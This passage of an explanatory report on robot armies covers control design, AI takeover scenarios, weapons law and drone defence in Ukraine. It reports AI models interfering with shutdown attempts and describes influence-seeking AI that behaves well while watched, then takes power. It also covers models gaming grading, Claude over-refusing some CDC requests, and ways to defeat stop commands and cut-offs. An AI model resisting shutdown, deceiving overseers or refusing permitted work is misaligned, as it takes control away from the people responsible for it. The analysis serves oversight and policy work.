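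Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions, each under one of those laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

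Anthropic therefore remains on the blacklist. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

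Without waiting for the courts, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements by June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Michael said that month the move was about two-thirds complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plan for the rest. A state that loses one supplier can apparently replace it in about eight months, as long as other suppliers are willing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers' models were among the candidates to replace Claude.

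Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. Lin found that they existed only in the contract, and that the company could neither directly see how the department used Claude nor access the deployed system. Claude's training can also cause it to refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version declined some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but a battlefield commander might not have time to wait for a fix.

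Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army can't plan properly if a key supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This objection would be much stronger if the supplier could switch the system off. Such a switch might stop an illegal war, but it would also let a chief executive bargain with an elected government, and it would be a target for hackers. A contract clause avoids both dangers, but it can't stop a government that is willing to break it or find another supplier.

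### When nobody is in command

A coup plotter may also be wrong about whom the robots obey. Forethought points out that an AI with hidden goals of its own could help someone seize power and then take that power for itself. In this fifth route, the AI acts against everyone, including its owner.

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described how AI systems might take control. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results they can measure. Some systems may learn to seek influence, because influence helps with almost any task. While people can still correct or replace them, these systems do best by behaving well, so people trust them with more and more of the economy and the army.

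Then a war, a large cyberattack or some other crisis exposes a few automated systems to conditions unlike any in their training, and they act strangely. Their behaviour disrupts other systems, which fail in turn. People can't switch everything off because they depend on these systems for food and electricity, and the systems that were seeking influence no longer have an incentive to behave well. In this account, no single person or system has to plan an uprising. It resembles a common failure, except that it spreads between systems with different software and some of them gain from it.

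A machine army would make such a crisis worse. If the shock was a war, the government would be least willing to switch off its robots just when they were most likely to malfunction. Troops might also be unable to retake a power station or data centre that armed robots were guarding.

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He was still concerned that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

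In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment (goals or behaviour their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to safeguards or training. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

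Christiano and METR could both be right, since he was forecasting three years ahead and METR was judging existing models. METR's review covered only one company, and the review's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve.

Sceptics doubt that an AI would want power. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, 2019) argues that humans seek dominance because evolution shaped them as social animals, and that intelligent machines need not share this drive. This is a good reply to films in which robots hate people, but it is less effective against Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems seek influence because training rewarded it or because it helps them achieve something else.

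Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail long before anyone gave it an army. This gradual process should catch clumsy systems, but it might miss one that behaved well because it knew people were still checking. A frightened government might also skip the early stages. The best evidence for the objection is how slowly armies have handed over control to AI so far, even in Ukraine.

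The sceptics can also point to the AI's dependence on people. A takeover within Christiano's three years would come before the end of 2029, and robots will almost certainly be unable to run the world's mines, power stations and chip factories by then. An AI that killed or drove away the people who work there would soon lose its electricity. It could try to persuade or threaten them into staying at work, or wait until robots could replace them. If it waited, it would have good reason to be helpful in the meantime, and its good behaviour would make people more willing to build the robots.

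## Keeping command: off switches, divided authority and human control

An owner who builds a machine army despite these risks has to decide how to stop the robots and who may give the order. The owner can borrow some methods from factory engineers, who have long experience of stopping machines, and from armed forces, which have spent decades dividing authority over nuclear weapons.

### Four ways to stop a force

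A robot can be stopped in several ways. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes cutting the power at once from bringing the machine to a controlled halt first. A humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over, perhaps with a loaded rifle, so it should crouch before switching off. The owner also needs an order to hold fire but keep moving, because robots that froze in the open at every pause would be easy to destroy.

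A stop command is a radio message that each robot must receive, recognise as genuine and obey. The owner can sign the message with a secret key, and each robot can check the signature with a matching public key. The public key can't be used to forge new messages, so an enemy who captures a robot can't use it to stop the others. But anyone who steals the secret key can halt the whole army, and the command fails if jamming blocks it or an intruder has altered the software that acts on it.

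With expiring permission, each robot carries an authorisation that runs out at a set time, and the robot stops unless its owner renews it. Governments have applied this idea to weapons since 1907, when a Hague convention banned drifting sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. A 1996 UN protocol covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and allows at most one in ten to fail to destroy itself within 30 days and at most one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. Mines that fail to destroy themselves usually stop working because a battery inside runs flat. Robots would need trustworthy clocks, since a plotter who could set the clocks back could extend the permission indefinitely.

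A physical cut-off is a switch or relay on each machine that disconnects the motors or the firing circuit whatever the control computer is doing. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is one reason to keep the cut-off outside the software. Relays can stick, though. If each robot has one relay and it sticks once in 1,000 attempts, about 1,000 robots in an army of a million would keep running. If each robot has two relays and either can cut the power, both must stick for the cut-off to fail. That would happen once in a million attempts if the relays failed independently, leaving about one robot running. But both relays may come from the same bad batch. If 5% of failures affect both, about 50 robots would keep running.

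An off button on a robot's back can be used only by someone close enough to press it, which could include an enemy. A cut-off relay that works at a distance needs a radio signal, which the enemy can jam. In an army made up entirely of robots, those that do the repairs could also remove the cut-offs or build new robots without them.

The slowest method is to have a separate organization control the robots' ammunition, charging and repair. After the Second World War, the United States put its nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, while the armed forces kept the aircraft. During the 1950s the military took over most of the weapons because it feared that a war would leave no time for a handover.

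Withholding supplies works without a radio link or trustworthy software. Humanoids that run for two to five hours on a charge would stop the same day, but a tracked robot that parks with a loaded gun could remain dangerous for weeks. The method fails if the commander has hoarded batteries and ammunition, or if the robots seize the depot. The people who hold the supplies therefore need their own guards, and an army made up entirely of machines would have no people holding its supplies.

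| Method | What it needs | Time to stop the force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Radio link, secure key, sound software | Seconds | Jamming, or a stolen key |
| Expiring permission | Reliable clocks, regular renewal | Up to the length of the permission | An enemy can block the renewals |
| Physical cut-off | A separate circuit on every robot | Seconds after someone triggers it | Hard to reach, and repairers can remove it |
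| Supplies in other hands | Independent, guarded depots | Hours to weeks | Hoarding or seizure |

An owner can use all four methods together. Each added method makes the robots less likely to keep fighting when ordered to stop, but more likely to stop when they shouldn't.

### When the signal is lost

If robots halt whenever they lose their signal, an enemy can stop them by jamming it, but if they carry on, nobody can recall them. Every remotely controlled weapon has some version of this link-loss dilemma.

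Drone crews have already lost control of their aircraft. In August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone, the Fire Scout, lost contact with its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it from flying back to base by itself as it was meant to, and it travelled 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control. A year earlier, an American fighter had shot down a Reaper attack drone over Afghanistan because the drone's crew could no longer command it.

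A safe-looking default can also help an enemy. Iran captured an American RQ-170 spy drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said his team jammed the drone's communications link, which made it head for home on autopilot. He said they then fed it false navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction.

Expiring permission turns the dilemma into a question of how long the robots may go without a signal. Suppose the owner tries to renew each robot's permission every ten minutes, and jamming lets only one attempt in five through. A robot stands idle if every attempt within the length of its permission has failed, so

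share of robots idle = 0.8ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts in that time. The table applies this to 10,000 robots. The last column gives the distance that a robot cut off from its owner could cover at 1.5 metres per second before its permission ran out.

| Permission lasts | Robots idle at any moment | Distance before it expires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 2,600 | 5.4 km |
| 2 hours | about 690 | 10.8 km |
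| 6 hours | about 3 | 32 km, with fresh batteries |

Six hours looks far better for fighting, but it would give a rogue unit plenty of time to cross a capital city and occupy the parliament. It also protects only against patchy jamming, because an enemy who could block every message for six hours would still stop the whole force.

Permissions should last longer at the front than at home. At the front, an enemy is certain to jam the robots, and a unit that halts when its permission expires may be lost. In the owner's own capital, jamming is unlikely, and robots that ignore a recall could end constitutional government. Each permission should also be valid only within a marked area, to stop a plotter from marching robots home from the front while their long permissions last. The robots would then need to know their location even when someone was feeding them false navigation signals.

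An owner can also set different rules for moving, choosing targets and firing. A robot that loses its link could drive home, or finish an attack that a person had already approved but not start a new one. Under the 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lost communications were allowed to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen.

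Self-defence is harder to fit into such a rule. A robot that needs a signal before it can shoot back is easy to capture, but without that requirement it could fire into a crowd because one person in it had a gun.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear planners have faced a similar problem since the 1950s. Their weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, but measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma.

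In 1960 members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft on alert, with allied pilots, carrying American nuclear bombs. Sometimes only a lone American sentry with a rifle could stop a pilot from taking off with one. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons stationed there. A locked weapon stays inert until someone enters a code held by people elsewhere. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. The lock sits deep inside, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it.

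The two-person rule guards against a traitor or a madman in the ranks. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its codes, and each of the two people must understand the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centres for America's Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Each squadron has five of these centres. A launch normally takes matching commands from two of them, and the others can cancel a command that only one has sent.

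Armed forces that worry about being unable to fire may weaken the locks on their own weapons. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote that the air force set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros for years so that a missing code would never prevent a launch. The air force denies this. Whoever is right, an army that feared jamming could block its unlock codes would be tempted to leave its robots permanently unlocked.

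Britain chose to let its missile submarines fire without a signal, so that they can retaliate even if nobody is left to give an order. Every prime minister writes letters telling the submarines' commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This is tolerable because each submarine has a crew of well over 100 people, who would look for other evidence of an attack before they opened the letter.

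Nuclear locks are a limited guide to controlling robot armies, partly because they restrain pilots, thieves and junior officers far more than they restrain rulers. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone. Officers check that the order comes from the president, but nobody has a formal right to veto it. The remaining safeguard is that the people who must carry out the order might refuse. A ruler with a robot army could remove that safeguard by having software carry out the order instead.

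Nuclear weapons also sit unused on most days, so a lock that takes minutes to open causes little trouble, but robots would patrol and fight daily. Even so, a two-person rule would take surprisingly little labour. If 10,000 robots requested five attacks each per day and two officers each spent a minute on every request, the work would take about 1,670 hours a day, or roughly 210 officers on eight-hour shifts. A million robots would require about 21,000 officers, compared with the 4.2 million people needed to drive them. Delay and jamming are much bigger obstacles, because a target may be gone before the second officer has looked at it.

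Thieves need an aircraft or a lorry to move a stolen bomb, but a robot can walk away. An ordinary rifle has no coded lock, so if a humanoid can fire any weapon that a human can, its owner can lock only the robot or the gun store. A gun that a vehicle fires electrically is easier to control because designers can put a coded lock in the firing circuit.

### Three approvals out of five

The two-person rule is a small example of divided authority, in which an order takes effect only if several people approve it. Suppose five people hold keys to a machine army, perhaps two generals, a minister, a judge and the leader of the opposition, and any three can authorise an attack. Suppose also that each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve an order that he or she knows to be unlawful, and that these chances are independent. Then

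chance of three or more corrupt holders = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The ten in the first term is the number of ways to pick three people out of five. A single commander would have a 10% chance of being corrupt, so dividing authority among five people makes an unlawful attack about twelve times less likely.

Corrupt holders can also do harm by withholding their votes. The table shows both dangers for different rules.

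| Votes needed | Chance that corrupt holders can act alone | Chance that they can block everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

An owner can require more votes to attack than to halt, for example three or four for an attack and only two for a halt. Corrupt holders could then stop the robots unnecessarily about 8% of the time. An unnecessary halt would do little damage in peacetime but could lose the war if it came during a battle, so the owner might require three votes for a halt at the front.

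Cryptography can enforce such a rule without trusting a clerk to count the votes. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among five people so that any three can recover it. Take the curve

y = 7 + 2x + 3x²

where 7 is the secret. The five holders receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a curve of this type, so the first three holders can work backwards to the 7, for example by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40. Two points fit a curve through any secret at all, so two holders learn nothing useful. (Real systems do the arithmetic with very large numbers and keep only remainders.) Once three people have recovered the secret, though, whoever sees it can use it alone. Newer methods let the holders sign an order jointly without ever assembling the key.

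Cryptographic signatures protect only the orders. Someone who can update the robots' software can delete the signature check, so updates need at least as many approvals as attacks. Appointing key holders needs the same safeguard, because a president who can dismiss three of the five and name their replacements effectively holds three votes.

The 0.9% figure also depends on holders becoming corrupt independently. Suppose all of them are honest in four years out of five, but in the fifth there is a national emergency and each has a 50% chance of going along with an unlawful order. Each holder is still corrupt 10% of the time on average, but a majority is now corrupt in half of the emergency years, or 10% of all years, the same as with a single commander.

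Shared software has the same effect. If five copies of one AI model check each order, a flaw in that model produces five wrong votes. Even human holders lose much of their independence if they see the battlefield through the same program. If there is a 5% chance that an intruder controls what appears on all five screens, the chance that the holders approve an attack they should have rejected rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. Each holder would need a separate source of information, preferably including someone they could telephone.

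### Splitting the force and its makers

Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. If 2,000 robots in the capital might be enough, a cap of 500 per commander would force a plotter to recruit four commanders. An army of 100,000 robots would then need 200 commanders. If one in ten were willing to join and the plotter could not tell which, the chance that the first four approached would all agree would be about 0.01%. Anyone who refused might report the plot.

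This assumes that the commanders are people and that the robots obey only them. If a president can send orders straight to all 100,000 robots, the cap has no practical effect. Rulers can also promote loyal officers, and many have. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that leaders may not think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. Even a cap that a president could abolish in six months might do some good, because the legislature would have six months' warning.

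Rulers have long kept rival forces to protect themselves from their own armies. A 2018 study by the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that rival forces make coups more likely to fail. But creating a new force seemed to raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, apparently because the existing army resents it. In a robot army, the generals might still resent a rival force, even though the robots would not. Dividing an army also makes it harder for its parts to fight together.

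The United States is moving towards a more central structure. A four-star general or admiral, the highest rank in peacetime, will lead the new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). One purpose is to speed up buying, which has not kept pace with the technology. On 2 December 2026 Vincent reported that an internal memo had set deadlines for the next steps, two months after Hegseth proposed the command. A headquarters can train units and buy equipment without directing those units in battle, so the command does not by itself breach a cap. But it would hold the most dangerous power over every service's robots if it also controlled their software updates.

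Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for an intruder to capture the whole army. That benefit depends on the suppliers' products failing separately, but there is good evidence that they often won't.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain, because separate programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Today's AI developers may have even more in common, since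 they train their models on much of the same data and borrow each other's methods.

Different makers may also buy the same component. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, whichever company had built them. Many had to be repaired in person. Buying robots from four makers would offer little protection if all four used the same company's control system or the same radio network. An army that wants its robots to work together will be under pressure to standardise both.

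### When automated weapons go wrong

Armies have used highly automated weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for people to stop unaided. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed human error, lost communications, coding errors and cyberattacks among the causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Several of these causes combined during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

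The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in March. The Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The aircraft's electronic identification was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what was in the sky. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to recognise threats more than false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

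On 2 April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy Hornet. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a false missile track appeared, probably because several radars were interfering with one another. The crew had kept the battery's launchers on standby as a precaution. When headquarters ordered them to make the launchers ready, the firing computer was still in automatic mode and launched at once, which the people involved had not realised it would do.

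In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. That suited defending against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board pointed out that the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare error would eventually kill someone. It recommended giving operators more control.

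A machine army would multiply those chances. If a million robots each assessed 1,000 people a day and wrongly identified one person in a million as an attacker, they would make 1,000 such mistakes daily. A person who had to approve each attack could catch some of these mistakes, given enough time. But if one officer supervised 100 robots and each robot found a target every ten minutes, the officer would have six seconds per target, a tenth of the time the Patriot crew had.

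Keeping a weapon under tighter human control has drawbacks too. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun, the Phalanx, to shoot down incoming missiles, but the crew had left it on standby. People can also misuse a weapon that works correctly. During an exercise in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early.

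### The rules at the end of 2026

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that supplied the definition of an autonomous weapon. Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Hardware and software must be tested realistically. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or seek an operator's input. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement if there is an urgent military need.

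The US policy on autonomous weapons binds only the Defense Department, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out. It does not cover the CIA, the police or the border forces, so a president who wanted armed robots for use at home could turn to those agencies.

The directive's wording may soon change because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies that same month to adopt AI faster. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

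Congress may put some of the rules into law, which would stop a defence secretary from rewriting them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that a Senate committee completed in June. The draft would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses, and would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A weapons-testing office would check that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

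The draft would require an off switch, which the existing directive does not clearly do. But it focuses mainly on whether commanders can control their weapons, so robots that instantly obeyed both a president's unlawful order and a command to stop could pass all of these tests.

International rules are further off. The UN talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028.

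*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had marked all of its operative parts as disputed. In the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether it would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The talks will continue, but either country can veto any binding rule.

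Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, which suggests that a frightened country might not keep a promise to do without robots. Even a successful treaty might not address the largest danger. The proposals cover how a weapon selects and attacks its targets, so a president might comply with them while sending a million robots against a parliament, if a loyal officer approved every shot.

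The United States and China have made a vaguer promise. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That account does not mention military decisions or describe human control as something the two leaders agreed on.

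Bessent described the agreement to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen. Nobody has publicly defined a "major" operation or what it means for a human to be "involved". Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By contrast, after Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House issued a written statement, quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt of Reuters, that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

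Bessent's agreement, read loosely, would allow a ruler to personally order a million autonomous robots to invade a neighbour, since a human launched the operation. A strict reading would require a person to approve each attack, but the other side couldn't check whether anyone had. Inspectors can count missiles, but a robot that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can switch it between the two with a software update.

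## Stopping a machine army from outside

A country facing someone else's machine army doesn't hold the off switches, can't check promises about human control, and can't frighten the robots. If the argument's unstated sixth premise is true, that the only way to stop an army is to act on its soldiers' minds, then the country has no way to stop this one.

Every night, Ukraine defends itself against machines that cannot feel fear. In October 2026 its forces destroyed more than 8,000 Russian drones and missiles and neutralised more than 43,000 small battlefield drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). They used missiles, guns, other drones and radio interference, none of which depends on frightening the enemy.

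Destroying Russia's drones did not persuade it to stop sending them. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia has often lost more than 75% of its Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, and has accepted these losses to wear down Ukraine's defences. A defender in this position has to keep destroying machines until the attacker runs short of them or of something the machines need.

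### What the robots need

Human armies have also run short of fuel. In May 1944 Allied bombers began a sustained attack on the plants that made Germany's synthetic fuel. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later found that the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. Germany was still building thousands of aircraft, but it could not fuel them.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the 1943 attack on Germany's ball-bearing factories had no measurable effect on essential war production. In one October raid on Schweinfurt, the Americans lost 60 of their 291 bombers. Germany used up its stocks, spread production among more sites and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings. Bearings had looked like a bottleneck, much as precision reducers do for humanoid robots today. But an army can stockpile a part that lasts for months more easily than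 fuel it burns every day.

The table applies the same two questions to a machine army.

| What the robots need | How concentrated it is | How soon they would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Charged batteries | Many power sources, but fewer chargers near the front | Hours for a humanoid on the move, weeks for a parked vehicle |
| Radio links | A few satellite networks and many local radios | Seconds if someone steers from a distance, much later if the control brain is on board |
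| Parts and replacements | A few makers of some parts, but large stocks are possible | Weeks to months, depending on losses |
| Computing | A few data centres, or a computer in every robot | Seconds for a remote control brain, months if the owner only needs it for new software |
| Factories | A modest number of large sites | Months, once stocks run out |

An army's radio links can depend on a single company, which can cut them off without damaging anything. In early February 2026 SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellites, began requiring users to register their terminals through Ukraine's government. This cut off the unregistered terminals that Russian forces had been using, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026). Such pressure works only while an army relies on somebody else's network. DroneXL expected Russia to find a substitute, and Bidochko writes that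 Russia's own Rassvet satellites could eventually let it control drones throughout Ukraine.

Destroying a data centre would stop any robots it controlled, but not robots that control themselves with on-board computers. Their owner would still need data centres to train better software, so losing the data centres would leave the robots using old tactics against an enemy that was still learning.

Parts and replacements matter because robots at the front don't last long. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a Ukrainian robot-unit commander says that ground robots near Kupiansk once completed 12 to 15 missions but now manage three or four before drones or mines destroy them. If every robot had lasted three or four missions, Ukraine would have lost between 51,000 and 68,000 robots on its 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November.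 That would have used up a whole year's production, which StrategyPage's *Building Ukrainian Ground Combat Drones* (2026) puts at 50,000 or more. At 12 to 15 missions each, Ukraine would have lost between 14,000 and 17,000.

Robots must be lasting longer elsewhere, since the number of missions kept rising. Even so, an army with losses like these would be affected within weeks if its suppliers stopped delivering.

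### Power for 100,000 robots

Suppose an army has 100,000 humanoids, and each uses four battery charges of 2 kilowatt-hours a day. Then

energy per day = 100,000 × 4 × 2 kWh = 800,000 kWh, or 800 MWh

average power = 800 MWh / 24 hours ≈ 33 MW

A large gas-fired power station produces more than ten times the electricity these robots need. An enemy who tried to stop them by shutting down the national grid would cut off hospitals and water pumps long before the army, because the army needs little electricity and would get it first.

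Getting the electricity to the robots is much harder. At about 10 kilograms each, the 400,000 charged batteries would weigh 4,000 tonnes a day. If small armoured vehicles each carried a quarter of a tonne to the front at a time, they would make 16,000 trips a day, 15 times as many as all of Ukraine's ground robots made in November. Even if only a fifth of the robots were at the front, the vehicles would make 3,200 trips a day.

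The army could bring diesel forward instead and charge the batteries there. A small generator gets about 3.3 kilowatt-hours from a litre, so 800 MWh would take roughly 240,000 litres, which weigh only 200 tonnes. But running generators are noisy and visible to drones' thermal cameras. The army would also need 25,000 chargers if each charge took an hour and a half, since one charger could then do 16 a day.

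Solar panels would remove the need for deliveries, but each robot would require about ten square metres of them in good weather, which is too much to carry or easily hide.

The chargers and delivery vehicles are therefore a weaker point than the power stations. The owner could protect the system by spreading it out, though, since losing one charger in ten would reduce the robots' working time by only about a tenth.

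### What it costs to stop one machine

Ukraine and Russia have tried most of the cheap ways to stop robots on each other. To compare them, divide the price of an attempt by how often it works:

cost per kill = cost of one attempt / chance that it succeeds

Jamming costs almost nothing per attempt once the jammer is running, and CSIS reports that Ukraine has increasingly used electronic warfare to make Shahed drones miss because there are too many to shoot down. But jamming can't stop machines that guide themselves or drones steered through a fibre-optic cable (Robot Today, *Future warfare unmanned ground vehicles from logistics mules to front line robots*). Ukrainian ground robots that lose their link fall back on preprogrammed instructions, according to StrategyPage. In October, a Ukrainian robot drove itself 19 kilometres on a supply run (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously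 Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission*, 2026), which suggests that jamming will stop fewer ground robots as their software improves.

Guns and interceptor drones work whether or not the target uses a radio. An interceptor is a small, fast drone that rams another drone or explodes beside it. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms could make up to 1,000 a day, and in February interceptors accounted for 70% of the Shaheds brought down in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security. Mobile gun crews and automated anti-aircraft guns work alongside them. An adviser to the defence ministry said interceptors cost up to $3,000 on average and helped Ukraine stop as many as 90% of Shaheds, according to NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026).

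Russia then changed the type of drone Ukraine had to intercept. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked launches and interceptions through the year. Ukraine's interceptors gained the upper hand in the spring, even though Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May. Russia sent about 350 jet-powered drones in June and about 1,500 in July. Ukraine's leaders had not prepared for them, and the share of drones that got through rose.

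By late September Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Zoria also reports that President Zelensky said Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. In one week of November Ukraine shot down 77% of jet drones and 91% of other drones, but did not stop 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Ukraine's air defense regained much of its lost effectiveness within a few months, but Russian drones hit Ukrainian cities in the meantime.

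High-power microwaves can disable many drones at once by inducing damaging voltages in their circuits. In an August 2025 demonstration in Indiana, a weapon made by the American company Epirus brought down all 61 drones, 49 of them with a single pulse. Fibre-optic cables and self-guidance do not protect a drone, because the pulse acts directly on its electronics. Britain's defence ministry says a similar weapon costs about 10 pence per shot to fire and has a range of up to a kilometre.

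The 10 pence figure excludes the price of the weapon. In 2023 the US Army agreed to pay Epirus $66 million for four prototypes, or $16.5 million each. One would have to bring down 5,500 drones to match the price per kill of a $3,000 interceptor that never missed. Microwave weapons are also less effective against armour. The strength of the electric field is inversely proportional to distance, so if a ground robot's metal body weakened the field tenfold, a weapon with a range of a kilometre would have to be within 100 metres. These weapons' successes against light plastic drones are therefore weak evidence that they would stop tracked vehicles.

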